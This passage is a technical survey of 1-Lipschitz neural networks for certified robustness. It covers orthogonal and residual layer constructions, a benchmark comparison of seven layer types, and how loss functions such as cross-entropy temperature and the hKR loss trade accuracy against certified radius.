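In the Euclidean norm, ReLU turned out to be usable after all. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Their layer is

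$$x \mapsto x - \tau\, W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}.$$

Adding a correction to the input can raise the Lipschitz constant above 1, but this layer prevents that by using its weights twice, as $W$ and as $W^\top$. Where the layer is differentiable, its derivative is $I - \tau W^\top D W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with zeros and ones on the diagonal. The subtracted matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so the derivative is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 and can't lengthen any vector.

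If we choose $W = (-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2})$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 2$, the layer turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(\max\{x_1,x_2\},\ \min\{x_1,x_2\})$, which is MinMax. The layer leaves its input unchanged when the ReLU unit is off and reflects it, swapping the two entries, when the unit is on. Both operations preserve the input's length. The theorem about linear networks doesn't apply because it assumes that the whole signal passes through the activation function, and here most of it bypasses that function.

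Murari and colleagues proved that networks of such layers can represent every scalar 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces, and that these networks are dense in all scalar 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region. Their proof lets the width and depth grow. It also doesn't limit the norm of the first linear map, which carries the input into the network's wider hidden space, as long as the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

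This last condition matters because the residual networks used in practice limit the norm of the first map, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory doesn't establish density for these networks. Brau and colleagues go further than the proof when they read the theorem as evidence that the skip connection is sufficient for expressive power in current residual designs.

A second theorem closes the gap by changing the architecture. With specially constrained linear maps between the residual layers, networks of width $d + 3$ are still dense for $d$ inputs, and every part has an explicit norm limit. Some of these maps aren't 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, but every complete network is. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) relies on the density result in a proof about transformers.

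### Several outputs

These Euclidean theorems concern a single score, but a classifier for ten classes outputs ten scores. For vector-valued functions, Anil and colleagues proved density only with the maximum norm on both inputs and outputs. Murari and colleagues showed that their residual networks can approximate any vector-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, but the approximating networks may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. In 2026, Brau and colleagues wrote that the general vector-valued case was still open.

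One can instead approximate each score separately, as *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026) does when it uses GroupSort networks to solve differential equations. If each of $m$ outputs is 1-Lipschitz, the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the combined output can be as large as $\sqrt{m}$, so the general bound for 100 classes is 10.

The certified radius shrinks much less than this suggests. If each score can move by at most $\|\delta\|_2$, the gap between the top score and a rival can close by at most $2\|\delta\|_2$. The certified radius is then the margin divided by 2 instead of $\sqrt2$, whatever the number of classes. The scalar density theorems therefore support classifiers with many classes, though with a radius about 29% smaller for the same margin.

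## 2019 to 2024: layers that are 1-Lipschitz by construction

Anil and colleagues had shown why weight matrices should preserve length, but they orthogonalised only fully connected layers, and image classifiers consist mostly of convolutions. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers proposed at least eight kinds of layer that are 1-Lipschitz whatever values their parameters take, apart from small numerical errors. All eight also work as convolutions, but they differ greatly in how much time and memory they need.

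### From penalties to parametrisations

In a Parseval network, the penalty competes with the classification loss, which leaves the network only roughly 1-Lipschitz. A *parametrisation* avoids this competition. The network stores free parameters $\theta$ and computes its weights as $W = \Phi(\theta)$, where the fixed map $\Phi$ only produces matrices with spectral norm at most 1. The network is therefore 1-Lipschitz at every step of training. Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$, using the chain rule to carry the gradient back through $\Phi$. But, as Brau and colleagues point out, every layer has to evaluate $\Phi$ on each forward pass and differentiate it on each backward pass. After training, one can often compute $W$ once and store it.

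Spectral normalisation is already a map of this kind, but it can leave a lot of slack. Take the two matrices from the first section, which double one coordinate and halve the other. Dividing each by its norm of 2 gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product bound is 1 and the true constant is 0.25, so a certificate based on the bound is four times too small.

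Orthogonal matrices have no such slack, because no direction is stretched more than another. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are orthogonal, then

$$(W_2W_1)^\top W_2W_1 = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top W_1 = I,$$

so their product is orthogonal too. MinMax only permutes its inputs at almost every point. The derivative of a network that alternates orthogonal matrices with MinMax is therefore itself orthogonal almost everywhere, and the true constant equals the bound of 1.

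This argument can fail when layers change width. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs can have orthonormal rows, $WW^\top = I$, and a layer with more outputs can have orthonormal columns, $W^\top W = I$. Luo and colleagues prove that both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of several narrowing layers still has orthonormal rows, but widening and then narrowing can lose the signal. If one layer maps $x$ to $(x, 0)$ and the next keeps only the second coordinate, the output is always zero.

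### Maps onto the orthogonal matrices

Björck's iteration, which repeats the Parseval step with $\beta = 0.5$, is one such map. It takes a free matrix $\theta$ to the nearest orthogonal matrix, $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$. Xu and colleagues used this formula in 2022 for their *LOT* layer (layer-wise orthogonal training), approximating the inverse square root with ten rounds of Newton's method.

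Another map uses *skew-symmetric* matrices, which change sign when transposed. Any square matrix $\theta$ gives one, $A = \theta - \theta^\top$. The matrix exponential

$$\exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2!} + \frac{A^3}{3!} + \cdots$$

is then orthogonal. Transposing the series term by term gives $\exp(A)^\top = \exp(A^\top) = \exp(-A)$. Since $A$ and $-A$ commute, their exponentials multiply as ordinary numbers' exponentials do, so

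$$\exp(A)^\top\exp(A) = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = \exp(0) = I.$$

In two dimensions, every skew-symmetric matrix has a single free number $t$, and its square is $-t^2I$. The even terms of the series therefore add up to $\cos t$ times the identity, and the odd terms supply the sines:

$$\exp\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -t \\ t & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t & -\sin t \\ \sin t & \cos t \end{pmatrix}.$$

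This is a rotation by the angle $t$. Gradient descent can move $t$ anywhere and the matrix stays a rotation.

In practice one has to cut the series short. For $t = 1$, stopping after the $A^4$ term shortens every vector by 0.6%, and stopping after $A^5$ lengthens every vector by 0.09%, which violates the 1-Lipschitz bound. With twelve terms the error is about one part in a billion.

The *Cayley transform* also starts from a skew-symmetric matrix but needs no series:

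$$Q = (I - A)(I + A)^{-1}.$$

Transposing swaps the signs, so $Q^\top Q = (I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$. The four factors commute, so they cancel to $I$. Computing $Q$ takes one matrix inversion. Luo and colleagues note that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix that has −1 as an eigenvalue. In two dimensions it gives a rotation by $2\arctan t$ (in the opposite direction), so a half-turn would need an infinite $t$. Training can still get arbitrarily close to a half-turn.

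### Rescaling instead of orthogonalising

The *almost-orthogonal layer* (AOL) of Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, is cheaper because it only rescales the columns of a free matrix $P$. Write $M = P^\top P$, whose entries measure how much the columns of $P$ overlap. The layer uses the weight $PD$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries

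$$d_i = \Big(\sum_j |M_{ij}|\Big)^{-1/2}.$$

The bound follows from the inequality $2|ab| \le a^2 + b^2$ and the symmetry of $M$:

$$\|PDx\|_2^2 = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,d_ix_i\,d_jx_j \le \sum_{i,j} |M_{ij}|\,\frac{d_i^2x_i^2 + d_j^2x_j^2}{2} = \sum_i d_i^2x_i^2\sum_j|M_{ij}| = \|x\|_2^2.$$

If the columns are perpendicular, $M$ is diagonal, and the rescaling just gives every column length 1. If they overlap, the layer shrinks some inputs. For example, the columns $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ give $M$ row sums of 2 and 3. The rescaled matrix has a largest singular value of exactly 1, and the other is about 0.41. Prach and Lampert found that the trained weight matrices end up close to orthogonal, although the rescaling does not require this.

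### Why convolutions are harder

A convolution slides a small *kernel* of weights across the picture and computes each output pixel from the patch beneath it. It is a linear map, so it can be written as a matrix. With 64 channels (values per pixel) on a 32 × 32 picture, the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or about 4.3 billion entries, while a 3 × 3 kernel for the same layer has 36,864 weights. Even if orthogonalising the full matrix were feasible, the result would generally be a convolution with a kernel as large as the picture.

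Orthogonalising the kernel alone doesn't work either, because neighbouring patches overlap. For example, the kernel $(1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2)$ has length 1, but when it is applied to a row of pixels that all equal 1, every output is $\sqrt2$, so the convolution stretches the signal by $\sqrt2$. Dividing the kernel by a large enough factor makes the convolution 1-Lipschitz, but not orthogonal.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a one-channel convolution with a small kernel and *circular padding*, where the picture wraps around at its edges, preserves length only if the kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the picture and flip its sign, so an orthogonal convolution that does more has to mix channels.

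### Building the kernel

*Block convolution orthogonal parametrisation* (BCOP), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines shifts with mixing. Let $x_i$ be the vector of channel values at pixel $i$ in a row, and let $N$ be a projection onto some of the directions in channel space, so that $N = N^\top = N^2$. The basic step is a kernel two pixels wide:

$$y_i = N x_i + (I - N)\,x_{i+1}.$$

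It takes one part of the signal from the pixel itself and the other part from its neighbour. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add. Summed over the whole row, with the last pixel wrapping round to the first,

$$\sum_i \|y_i\|_2^2 = \sum_i \left(\|Nx_i\|_2^2 + \|(I-N)x_i\|_2^2\right) = \sum_i \|x_i\|_2^2.$$

For a 3 × 3 kernel, BCOP chains two horizontal steps, two vertical steps and one orthogonal matrix that mixes the channels within each pixel. It builds these parts from five matrices computed with Björck's iteration. Multiplying the parts out gives an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel. BCOP has too few parameters to represent every orthogonal convolution.

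AOL can also work on the kernel, by convolving it with itself to get the overlaps for the full matrix and then rescaling each channel. For both BCOP and AOL, one can store the finished kernel after training, so prediction takes exactly as much compute as with an ordinary convolution.

*Skew orthogonal convolution* (SOC), which Singla and Feizi published in 2021, applies the exponential. It starts from a kernel $L$ whose full matrix is skew-symmetric, and computes

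$$x + L \star x + \frac{L \star L \star x}{2!} + \cdots,$$

where $\star$ stands for convolution. It uses five terms in training and twelve for prediction. Each extra term is another convolution over the picture, and together they act like one convolution with a much larger kernel. SOC works these terms out afresh for every input, so Brau and colleagues count it as an exception among the kernel methods, with no small finished kernel to store.

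### Working in the frequency domain

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. With circular padding, a convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the vector of channel values at that frequency by a small complex matrix. The transform preserves length (up to a constant factor), so the convolution is orthogonal exactly when each of these small matrices preserves length. Any map that makes dense layers orthogonal can therefore be applied to the matrix at each frequency. Trockman and Kolter did this with the Cayley transform in 2021, and LOT does it with the inverse square root.

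Working in the frequency domain removes the difficulty with overlapping patches, but a 32 × 32 picture has 1,024 frequencies, each with its own matrix. Even after symmetry halves the work, a Cayley layer must invert about 512 matrices at every training step. Transforming the result back would give a kernel as large as the picture, so these layers stay in the frequency domain and run a Fourier transform and its inverse even at prediction time. The finished matrices can be stored, but they take up much more room than a kernel. By the count in the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024), a Cayley layer on a 32 × 32 picture stores about 57 times as many numbers as a 3 × 3 kernel with the same channels, and a LOT layer about 114 times as many.

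### Layers that include the activation function

Meunier and colleagues took a different approach in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021). Their *convex potential layer* (CPL) is

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b),$$

with any matrix $W$. This is the residual layer that Murari and colleagues later analysed, with the largest step size that their condition permits. The derivative argument in the previous section covered ReLU. The following argument needs no derivatives and works for any activation function $\sigma$ that acts on one number at a time, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz.

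Take two inputs that differ by $d$. Let $u = Wd$ be the difference before the activation function and $v$ the difference after it. Because $\sigma$ never decreases and never stretches, each $v_i$ lies between 0 and $u_i$. Hence $v_i^2 \le u_iv_i$, and summing gives $\|v\|_2^2 \le u\cdot v$. With step size $\tau$, the outputs differ by $d - \tau W^\top v$, and

$$\|d - \tau W^\top v\|_2^2 = \|d\|_2^2 - 2\tau\,u\cdot v + \tau^2\|W^\top v\|_2^2 \le \|d\|_2^2 - \tau\left(2 - \tau\|W\|_2^2\right)\|v\|_2^2.$$

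The bracket is zero when $\tau = 2/\|W\|_2^2$ and positive for any smaller positive step, so the distance between the two inputs can't grow. A larger step could overshoot. For example, with $W = 1$, ReLU and $\tau = 3$, a positive $x$ would become $-2x$.

CPL divides by the square of a single number, so one strongly stretched direction shrinks the correction from every unit. The *SDP-based Lipschitz layer* (SLL), from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), gives every hidden unit its own step size. (SDP stands for semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation with matrix constraints.) The layer is

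$$x \mapsto x - 2W^\top T\,\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $T$ is a positive diagonal matrix that AOL's rescaling chooses so that $W^\top T^{1/2}$ has norm at most 1. The proof for CPL carries over almost unchanged. The cross term removes at least $4\,v^\top Tv$ from the squared distance, and the last term adds back at most the same amount. SLL also needs no separate estimate of $\|W\|_2$.

The *Sandwich layer*, which Wang and Manchester proposed in 2023, has no skip connection. It puts the activation function between two matrices and constrains them jointly:

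$$x \mapsto \sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bx + b\right), \qquad AA^\top + BB^\top = I.$$

A version of the Cayley transform produces $A$ and $B$ together, and $\Psi$ is a positive diagonal matrix. The joint constraint admits functions that separate limits on the two matrices exclude. If $A$ is the column $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, $B$ is the column $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, $\Psi = I$ and $b = 0$, the condition holds and the layer becomes

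$$x \mapsto \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

Huster and colleagues got a layerwise Lipschitz bound of 2 for this two-unit network, which here has a proven bound of 1.

### Comparing the layers

It is hard to tell which of these layers is best from the papers that introduced them, because their networks ranged from about 2 million to 236 million parameters and training times also differed. Meunier and colleagues, for example, compared CPL with SOC and Cayley, but used a different architecture for each because the layers were too dissimilar to share one.

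Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, tested seven of the layers in the same convolutional architecture, with MinMax, the same loss and the same optimiser. They trained each network for 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 GPU, rather than for a fixed number of passes through the data. They used four network sizes, from about 1.5 million to 100 million parameters, and four image datasets. For nearly every combination, they first tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the best CRA at 36/255 on held-out training images.

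They reasoned that the layers have comparable expressive power, so all of them might reach similar accuracy if trained to completion. In practice, the training loss of these networks falls so slowly that training is never completed, so a layer's accuracy depends on how far the loss falls in the time available.

The table gives each layer's best CRA at 36/255, in per cent, across network sizes after 24 hours of training. The second column shows how many passes through the CIFAR training data a network completes in two hours at the second-largest size, which is about 25 million parameters for most layers. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny images, Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes at 64 × 64 pixels, and Imagenette has ten easily distinguished classes at 256 × 256.

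| Layer | Passes in 2 hours | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 201 | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 522 | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 11 | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | – |
| SLL | 353 | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 367 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 94 | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 70 | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

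SOC came first on both CIFAR sets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. The spread on CIFAR-10 is only about five percentage points, and the tables report a single figure for each setting, so gaps of a point or less may not mean much.

The layers differ far more in speed and memory use. CPL trained only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution, and SOC took about three times as long. For Cayley and LOT, the computation on the weights grows with the number of pixels and the cube of the number of channels, so doubling the channels multiplies it by eight. The largest LOT network didn't fit into 80 GB of memory. Cutting its Newton iterations from ten to two made it fit, but its accuracy was then no longer competitive. At prediction time, AOL and BCOP with stored kernels ran as fast as an ordinary network, while CPL and SLL needed two convolutions per layer.

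The ranking also depends on the time budget. On Imagenette, the medium-sized BCOP network's CRA rose from 15.6% after two hours to 80.1% after 24, while that of the CPL network of the same size rose from 73.5% to 82.4%. Image size matters too. SOC, which runs several convolutions over the whole image, fell to fourth place on Imagenette. BCOP, AOL and CPL did better there, and they use neither SOC's long series of convolutions nor the frequency domain.

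Exact orthogonality doesn't seem to be necessary for a layer to perform well, since CPL doesn't enforce it and came second on both CIFAR datasets. Speed doesn't explain the ranking either, because SOC and LOT are slow and did well. Prach and colleagues also found no sign that gradients vanish in AOL, CPL and SLL networks, which guarantee only an upper limit on the slope.

Their explanation is that a layer does well if it can easily leave its input unchanged. CPL, SLL and SOC contain something like a skip connection, AOL and LOT start training near the identity, and BCOP and Cayley do neither. They suspect that alternating MinMax with layers far from the identity makes the activations for different pictures more alike, which also makes the class scores more alike and shrinks the margins. The results fit this ordering only loosely. LOT beat SLL on all three datasets where both have a 24-hour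 result, and BCOP was second on Imagenette. The comparison didn't vary the skip connection or the starting weights on their own, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for most purposes, SOC where computing time hardly matters, and AOL or BCOP where predictions have to be fast. Two of them, Prach and Lampert, had designed AOL. CPL is sensitive to the starting weights. Its small network on CIFAR-100 reached a CRA of 29.8% after two hours, but the 10-hour and 24-hour runs failed with numerical errors.

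They left out the Sandwich layer because its gradients nearly vanished. In a small test network, the gradient's norm was about 0.18 at the last linear layer and 0.0000003 at the first convolution. They also left out ECO because it failed a simple check. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the spread of the activations over a batch of pictures can't increase from one layer to the next. It did increase with the code ECO's designers had published, so those layers were not 1-Lipschitz, at least in this network.

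### Cheaper orthogonal layers since 2024

BCOP's low rank on the CIFAR sets partly reflects how much computation it needs. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) describes a faster version, AOC, that also handles strides. A convolution with stride 2 moves two pixels at a time, which halves the picture's width and height. Earlier orthogonal layers mostly imitated this by turning each 2 × 2 block of pixels into extra channels, which quadruples the number of input channels. The computation needed for orthogonalising grows with the cube of the number of channels, so the paper estimates a 64-fold slowdown.

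AOC uses the fact that when the stride equals the kernel's width, the patches don't overlap, so orthogonalising the kernel is enough to make the convolution orthogonal. For a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, it merges a 2 × 2 BCOP kernel with an orthogonal 2 × 2 kernel that has stride 2. The number of channels between the two has to be chosen so that both have orthonormal rows or both have orthonormal columns, because of the problem with widening and narrowing described above. AOC also supports *grouped* convolutions, which process blocks of channels separately, and *dilated* ones, which spread the kernel's entries apart.

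The speed comes mainly from merging many small kernels in parallel. The paper reports timings for ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, on 224 × 224-pixel images. With batches of 128, a training step took 1.75 times as long with AOC as with ordinary convolutions, compared with 2.85 times with BCOP, 4.27 with Cayley and 4.86 with SOC. AOC needed 5.3 GB of memory and Cayley 19 GB, while the ordinary network needed 4.7 GB.

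AOC builds its kernels once per batch, whatever the batch size. With 512 images per batch, its extra training time fell to 13%, while BCOP still took about twice as long as the ordinary network. An AOC network with 41.3 million parameters had a CRA of 64.3% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, against 58.2% for the original BCOP network, which had 2.6 million. The architecture and training also differed, so size may not account for the whole gain.

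The maps for dense matrices have also come to require less computation. In 2024 Kai Hu and others replaced LOT's inverse square root with a *Cholesky decomposition*, which writes $\theta^\top\theta$ as $LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular. The matrix $W = \theta L^{-\top}$ is then orthogonal, since $W^\top W = L^{-1}LL^\top L^{-\top} = I$. The LipNeXt optimiser of Hu and colleagues needs no map, because it updates each matrix within the set of orthogonal matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, and LipNeXt uses fixed shifts of the picture instead of convolutions.

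## 2021 to 2022: is accuracy lost to the constraint or to the loss function?

By 2021 researchers could build layers that use nearly all of the slope the constraint permits, but the resulting classifiers were still far less accurate on unperturbed images than ordinary networks. Many people blamed the constraint. Huster and colleagues, for example, had suggested that representational limits might keep Lipschitz methods from working on harder problems. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argued that this is a misconception for classification, and that much of the lost accuracy is due to the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

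### Dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant

They first note that a feed-forward network $g$ made of standard layers has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$, even if nobody knows its value, so $f = g/L$ is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest, so $f$ and $g$ make the same prediction on every input and therefore have the same accuracy and the same adversarial examples.

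The argument also works if we limit every layer separately. ReLU and MinMax both satisfy $\sigma(cx) = c\,\sigma(x)$ for positive $c$, so we can divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm and shrink the biases to match. With two layers,

$$\frac{W_2}{\|W_2\|_2}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{W_1}{\|W_1\|_2}x + \frac{b_1}{\|W_1\|_2}\right) + \frac{b_2}{\|W_1\|_2\|W_2\|_2} = \frac{g(x)}{\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2}.$$

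Every layer now has norm 1, and the decision boundary hasn't moved. The limits on ReLU networks from 2018 are real, but they concern how steep a function can be, and a classifier only needs the right sign or the right winner. (In regression the values themselves matter, so there the constraint does exclude things.)

The same argument shows that being 1-Lipschitz doesn't make a network robust. Rescaling divides the margins and the Lipschitz constant by the same number, so small certified radii stay small. Brau and colleagues call a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins "certifiable but useless".

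Béthune and colleagues tested the claim about decision boundaries on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Their network had three dense layers with MinMax activations. Trained without data augmentation, it reached 99.96% accuracy on the training images and 1% on new ones, which is chance level.

In this experiment, a network trained with cross-entropy certified 38% of the training pictures at a radius of 36/255, and one trained with the hKR loss, described below, certified 91%. So a network can have large certified radii around pictures with meaningless labels, because the pictures lie far enough apart.

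### Why cross-entropy gives poor accuracy here

The usual loss for classification is *cross-entropy*. For two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ it is

$$\ell_\tau(f(x), y) = \log\left(1 + e^{-\tau y f(x)}\right).$$

Béthune and colleagues call $\tau$ the *temperature*. Most software sets it to 1 and most users never think about it. (Other papers divide by the temperature instead of multiplying, so that their high temperature is a low $\tau$.)

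For an unconstrained network $\tau$ hardly matters, because the network can rescale its scores by growing its weights. The loss approaches zero only if the scores of the two classes go to $+\infty$ and $-\infty$. Because two training pictures with different labels are a fixed distance apart, the slope between them, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, must then grow without limit. When Béthune and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST, the largest spectral norm among its layers grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy stayed at about 99%.

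A 1-Lipschitz network can't do this, so $\tau$ determines which pictures have the most influence on training. Each picture's influence on its own score is the size of the derivative, $\tau/(1 + e^{\tau y f(x)})$. Take one picture that the network classifies correctly with a score of 2, and another that it gets wrong by 0.1. With $\tau = 1$ the derivatives have sizes 0.12 and 0.52. Five pictures like the first then outweigh one like the second, and training will leave the error uncorrected to push the correct pictures further from the boundary. With $\tau = 8$ the derivative for the misclassified picture is about six million times larger than for the correct one, and training works almost entirely on pictures that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

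Béthune and colleagues used a toy example to show the effect on the boundary, drawing each class from a large cluster with 90% of the points and a small one with 10%. The network fitted the small clusters when $\tau$ was high but ignored them as noise when it was low.

With a tuned loss, a small convolutional network with no skip connections, batch normalisation or dropout reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pixel scale also helped. The trade-off experiments used pixel values from 0 to 256 instead of 0 to 1, which makes all distances 256 times larger and so has the same effect as multiplying $\tau$ by 256.

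*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) closed most of the remaining accuracy gap to ordinary networks. Its loss divides the scores by the sum of their standard deviation and a constant $t$. At $t = 0$ the size of the scores does not affect the loss, so training does not keep the margins large. The network reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a CRA of 0.0% at 36/255. At $t = 1/10$ small scores increase the loss, and the same architecture reached 76.8% accuracy and a CRA of 61.7%. No value of $t$ did well on both measures.

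I would therefore treat the question about clean accuracy as settled, at least on CIFAR-10.

Whether a network can have both high accuracy and large certificates, despite the trade-off between them, is a separate question.

### The most accurate end: the signed distance function

The *Bayes classifier* picks the more likely class at every input, so its decision boundary is the best possible. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to that boundary. The *signed distance function* $f(x)$ equals $d(x)$ on one side of the boundary and $-d(x)$ on the other.

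This function is 1-Lipschitz. If $x$ and $y$ lie on the same side and $z$ is the boundary point nearest to $y$, then $d(x) \le \|x - z\|_2 \le \|x-y\|_2 + d(y)$, and the same holds with $x$ and $y$ swapped. If $x$ and $y$ lie on opposite sides, the line segment between them crosses the boundary, so $d(x) + d(y) \le \|x - y\|_2$.

When $f(x)$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the decision boundary, the certificate $|f(x)|$ is exactly the distance $d(x)$ to the nearest adversarial example. No other 1-Lipschitz score with the same boundary has a larger certificate anywhere, because a 1-Lipschitz score that is zero on the boundary can have absolute value at most $d(x)$ at $x$. The gradient of $f$ has length 1 almost everywhere and points directly towards or away from the boundary, so the single step $x - f(x)\nabla f(x)$ lands on the boundary.

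The construction works for practically any boundary, however jagged. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a nearly fractal curve, and the network followed the outline closely. When there are several classes, they set the winning class's score to its distance $d(x)$ from the boundary and every other score to zero. The margin is then $d(x)$, so the standard formula certifies only $d(x)/\sqrt2$.

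Béthune and colleagues also show that if the two classes are a positive distance apart, there is a 1-Lipschitz network that makes no errors. This step relies on the density theorem of Anil and colleagues, which doesn't cover the orthogonal networks that Béthune and colleagues trained. Also, nobody can write down the signed distance function for real images, because the Bayes classifier is unknown.

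### The most robust end: the Wasserstein classifier

At the other extreme, we can maximize the average certificate. Béthune and colleagues count a certificate as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong, so the average is the mean of $y f(x)$, which they call the *mean certifiable robustness*.

Maximising it leads back to the Wasserstein distance, on which Anil and colleagues had tested their networks. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of the classes $+1$ and $-1$. A *transport plan* $\pi$ pairs up their mass, specifying how much of $P$ at each point $x$ goes to each point $z$ of $Q$. *Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality* is the theorem that the cheapest plan and the best 1-Lipschitz function give the same number, the *Wasserstein-1 distance*:

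$$\mathcal{W}_1(P,Q) = \min_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\pi}\|x - z\|_2 = \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}f(z).$$

For any plan and any 1-Lipschitz $f$, the gap on the right is the average of $f(x) - f(z)$ over the pairs, so it can't exceed the average of $\|x - z\|_2$. The theorem adds that the largest gap over all such $f$ equals the smallest average distance over all plans. If both classes are equally common, the mean of $y f(x)$ is half the gap, so the classifier with the highest mean certifiable robustness is the function that attains the Wasserstein distance. In a Wasserstein GAN, a kind of image generator, a network called the discriminator is trained to approximate the same function.

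A 1-Lipschitz function $f$ that attains the Wasserstein distance between two classes can be a terrible classifier. Béthune and colleagues prove this with points on a line. Class $-1$ has 20 points at 0, 4, 8, …, 76, and class $+1$ has 20 points at 3, 7, 11, …, 79. The optimal transport plan joins each $-1$ point to the $+1$ point 3 units to its right, so the Wasserstein distance is 3. To attain it, $f$ has to rise by exactly 3 within every pair. Consecutive pairs are only 1 unit apart, so $f$ can fall by at most 1 between them. It therefore climbs by at least 2 from each pair to the next.

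Adding a constant to $f$ doesn't change the gap, so we can put the threshold anywhere, but this doesn't help much. Both points in a pair far from the threshold get the same class, so only one of them is right. At most two pairs near the threshold are completely right, which gives 22 correct points out of 40, or 55%. (The paper gives 52.5%, which holds only if $f$ doesn't fall between pairs.) With more points, the accuracy approaches 50%.

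Yet a perfect 1-Lipschitz classifier exists. The signed distance function changes sign at 1.5, 3.5, 5.5 and so on, and certifies every point at a radius of at least 0.5. Its mean certifiable robustness is only 0.55, compared with 1.5 for the staircase. In the staircase's last pair, with the threshold in the middle, one point can be wrong by 17.5 and the other right by 20.5, so together they count as a net gain of 3 in the average.

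In *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2021), Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues reported the same weakness on "two moons", a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents. The crescents are easy to separate, but the scores of the two classes overlapped.

### Moving between the two ends

The temperature of cross-entropy moves a network from one end towards the other. For small $\tau$,

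$$\ell_\tau(f(x),y) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\tau\, y f(x)}{2},$$

so minimising the loss means maximising the mean of $y f(x)$, and the result is the Wasserstein classifier. As $\tau$ grows, the loss increasingly just counts errors.

The margin $m$ plays the same role in the *hinge loss*, $\max(0,\, m - y f(x))$. The loss is zero for every picture whose score exceeds $m$ on the correct side, so with a small $m$ training mostly corrects mistakes. If $m$ is larger than any score the network can reach, every picture contributes to the loss, and with balanced classes the hinge loss also reduces to the Wasserstein objective.

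Serrurier and colleagues combined the two objectives in their *hKR loss*. In the notation of Béthune and colleagues it is

$$-\,y f(x) + \alpha \max(0,\, m - y f(x)).$$

The Wasserstein term keeps pushing all the scores apart, including those for which the hinge is already zero, and the hinge term penalises errors and narrow margins. At $\alpha = 0$ only the Wasserstein term remains, and for very large $\alpha$ the hinge dominates.

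Serrurier and colleagues state that if the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the best function under this loss separates them perfectly with margin $\varepsilon$, whatever the weight $\alpha$ of the hinge term. This is false for small $\alpha$. In the example on the line with $m = 0.5$, the staircase has a loss of $-1.5 + 4.5\alpha$ and the best perfect classifier has a loss of $-0.6$, so the staircase has the lower loss whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.2. In practice people use much larger values, and Serrurier and colleagues use 50.

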